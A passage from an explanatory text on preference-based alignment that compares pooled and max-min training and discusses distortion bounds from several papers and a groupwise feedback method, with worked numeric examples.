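If group membership is unknown, the number of comparisons per person is critical. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that clustering is hopeless when unlabelled users may each supply only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain why. If A beats B half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may strongly want A and the other half B. An objective that protects the worst-off has to distinguish these cases, and one comparison per person isn't enough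 to do so. In some models of preference, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, under mild conditions.

### What protection costs the average

In the three-response example, max-min training lowers the average score from 0.8 to 0.5. If group two were only 1% of people, max-min training would produce the same policy, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A tiny group with extreme preferences can therefore have as much influence as everyone else combined.

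In the Tulu2-7B results, protecting the worst-off group did not lower the average. The max-min models also had the best average win rate on every dataset, but the groups in those experiments could agree on many answers. Ramesh and colleagues accept that a worst-group objective may be too conservative and explore a compromise between it and the ordinary objective. A developer can also set a fixed floor for each group and maximise the average while meeting those floors. In the example, a floor of 0.2 for group two would require B only 20% of the time and keep the average at 0.68. However, the developer again faces the problem of choosing a number on a learned scale.

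### How well does pooled training serve the average?

Pooled training may fail even by its own standard, average utility, which is one argument for replacing it. Gölz and colleagues measure this failure by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(k · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where a larger k means more consistent choices.

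Suppose that 60% of people value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.12. At k = 20, people almost always pick their favourite, so A wins 59% of comparisons. Pooled training then favours A, and the distortion is 0.4/0.12, or about 3.3. Less consistent choices help here because they depend on how strongly people prefer one option. At k = 1, people with a weak preference for A often pick B, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and training favours B.

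With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 10 at k = 20. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound with enough data. It looks for a policy that no other policy, within the same distance of the reference model, would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. For standard preference training, including DPO, they found that distortion can grow exponentially with k once the policy has to stay near the reference model.

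In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model gives. In a representative setting, standard training with clipped rewards has distortion roughly proportional to k · B, where B limits how far the log-probabilities of responses differ between these two sources. If the compared responses come from the reference model itself, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as with the best possible method. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by collecting comparisons on the reference model's own responses.

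The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says the result is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The bound doesn't support this claim when k is large, because at k = 20 even the best method can lose nine tenths of the achievable utility.

These results weaken the case for using max-min training to improve the average, but they don't address its main purpose, which is to protect the worst-off group. In the three-response example, always giving A has a distortion of 1, the best score for a policy that treats everyone alike, but it leaves group two with nothing.

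### A guarantee for every group

A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single policy this way. Its method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, aims to ensure that no fixed mixture of responses would be much more popular with any group than the responses its members receive.

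This is easy when the groups don't overlap, but a person can be young, conservative and a woman. Training separately for every combination of ten groups could take 1,024 policies and would split the data among them. The method keeps a mixture of responses for each of the ten groups, combines the mixtures for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. As data accumulate, the distortion bound from Gölz and colleagues holds for every group at once.

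The guarantee also doesn't require comparing scores across groups, because it measures each group against its own best fixed mixture. Brodkey and colleagues contrast it with minimising the largest group loss, which limits only the worst group's training loss and doesn't ensure that the other groups do as well as they could.

In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. This means the worst-off group got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed mixture instead of 78%. A second experiment used ratings that a language model invented for six answers to one question. Both experiments used a short list of options, so they don't show how well the method would work for a model that writes its own text.

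Small groups still require much more data, because for the same error bound, a group with 1% of users needs about 100 times as many users in total as a group that includes everyone. Knowing a user's groups also doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if membership is unrelated to preferences. Some answers, such as a public notice or a reply in a shared conversation, have to be the same for everyone, so the developer still has to choose between the average and the worst-off group.
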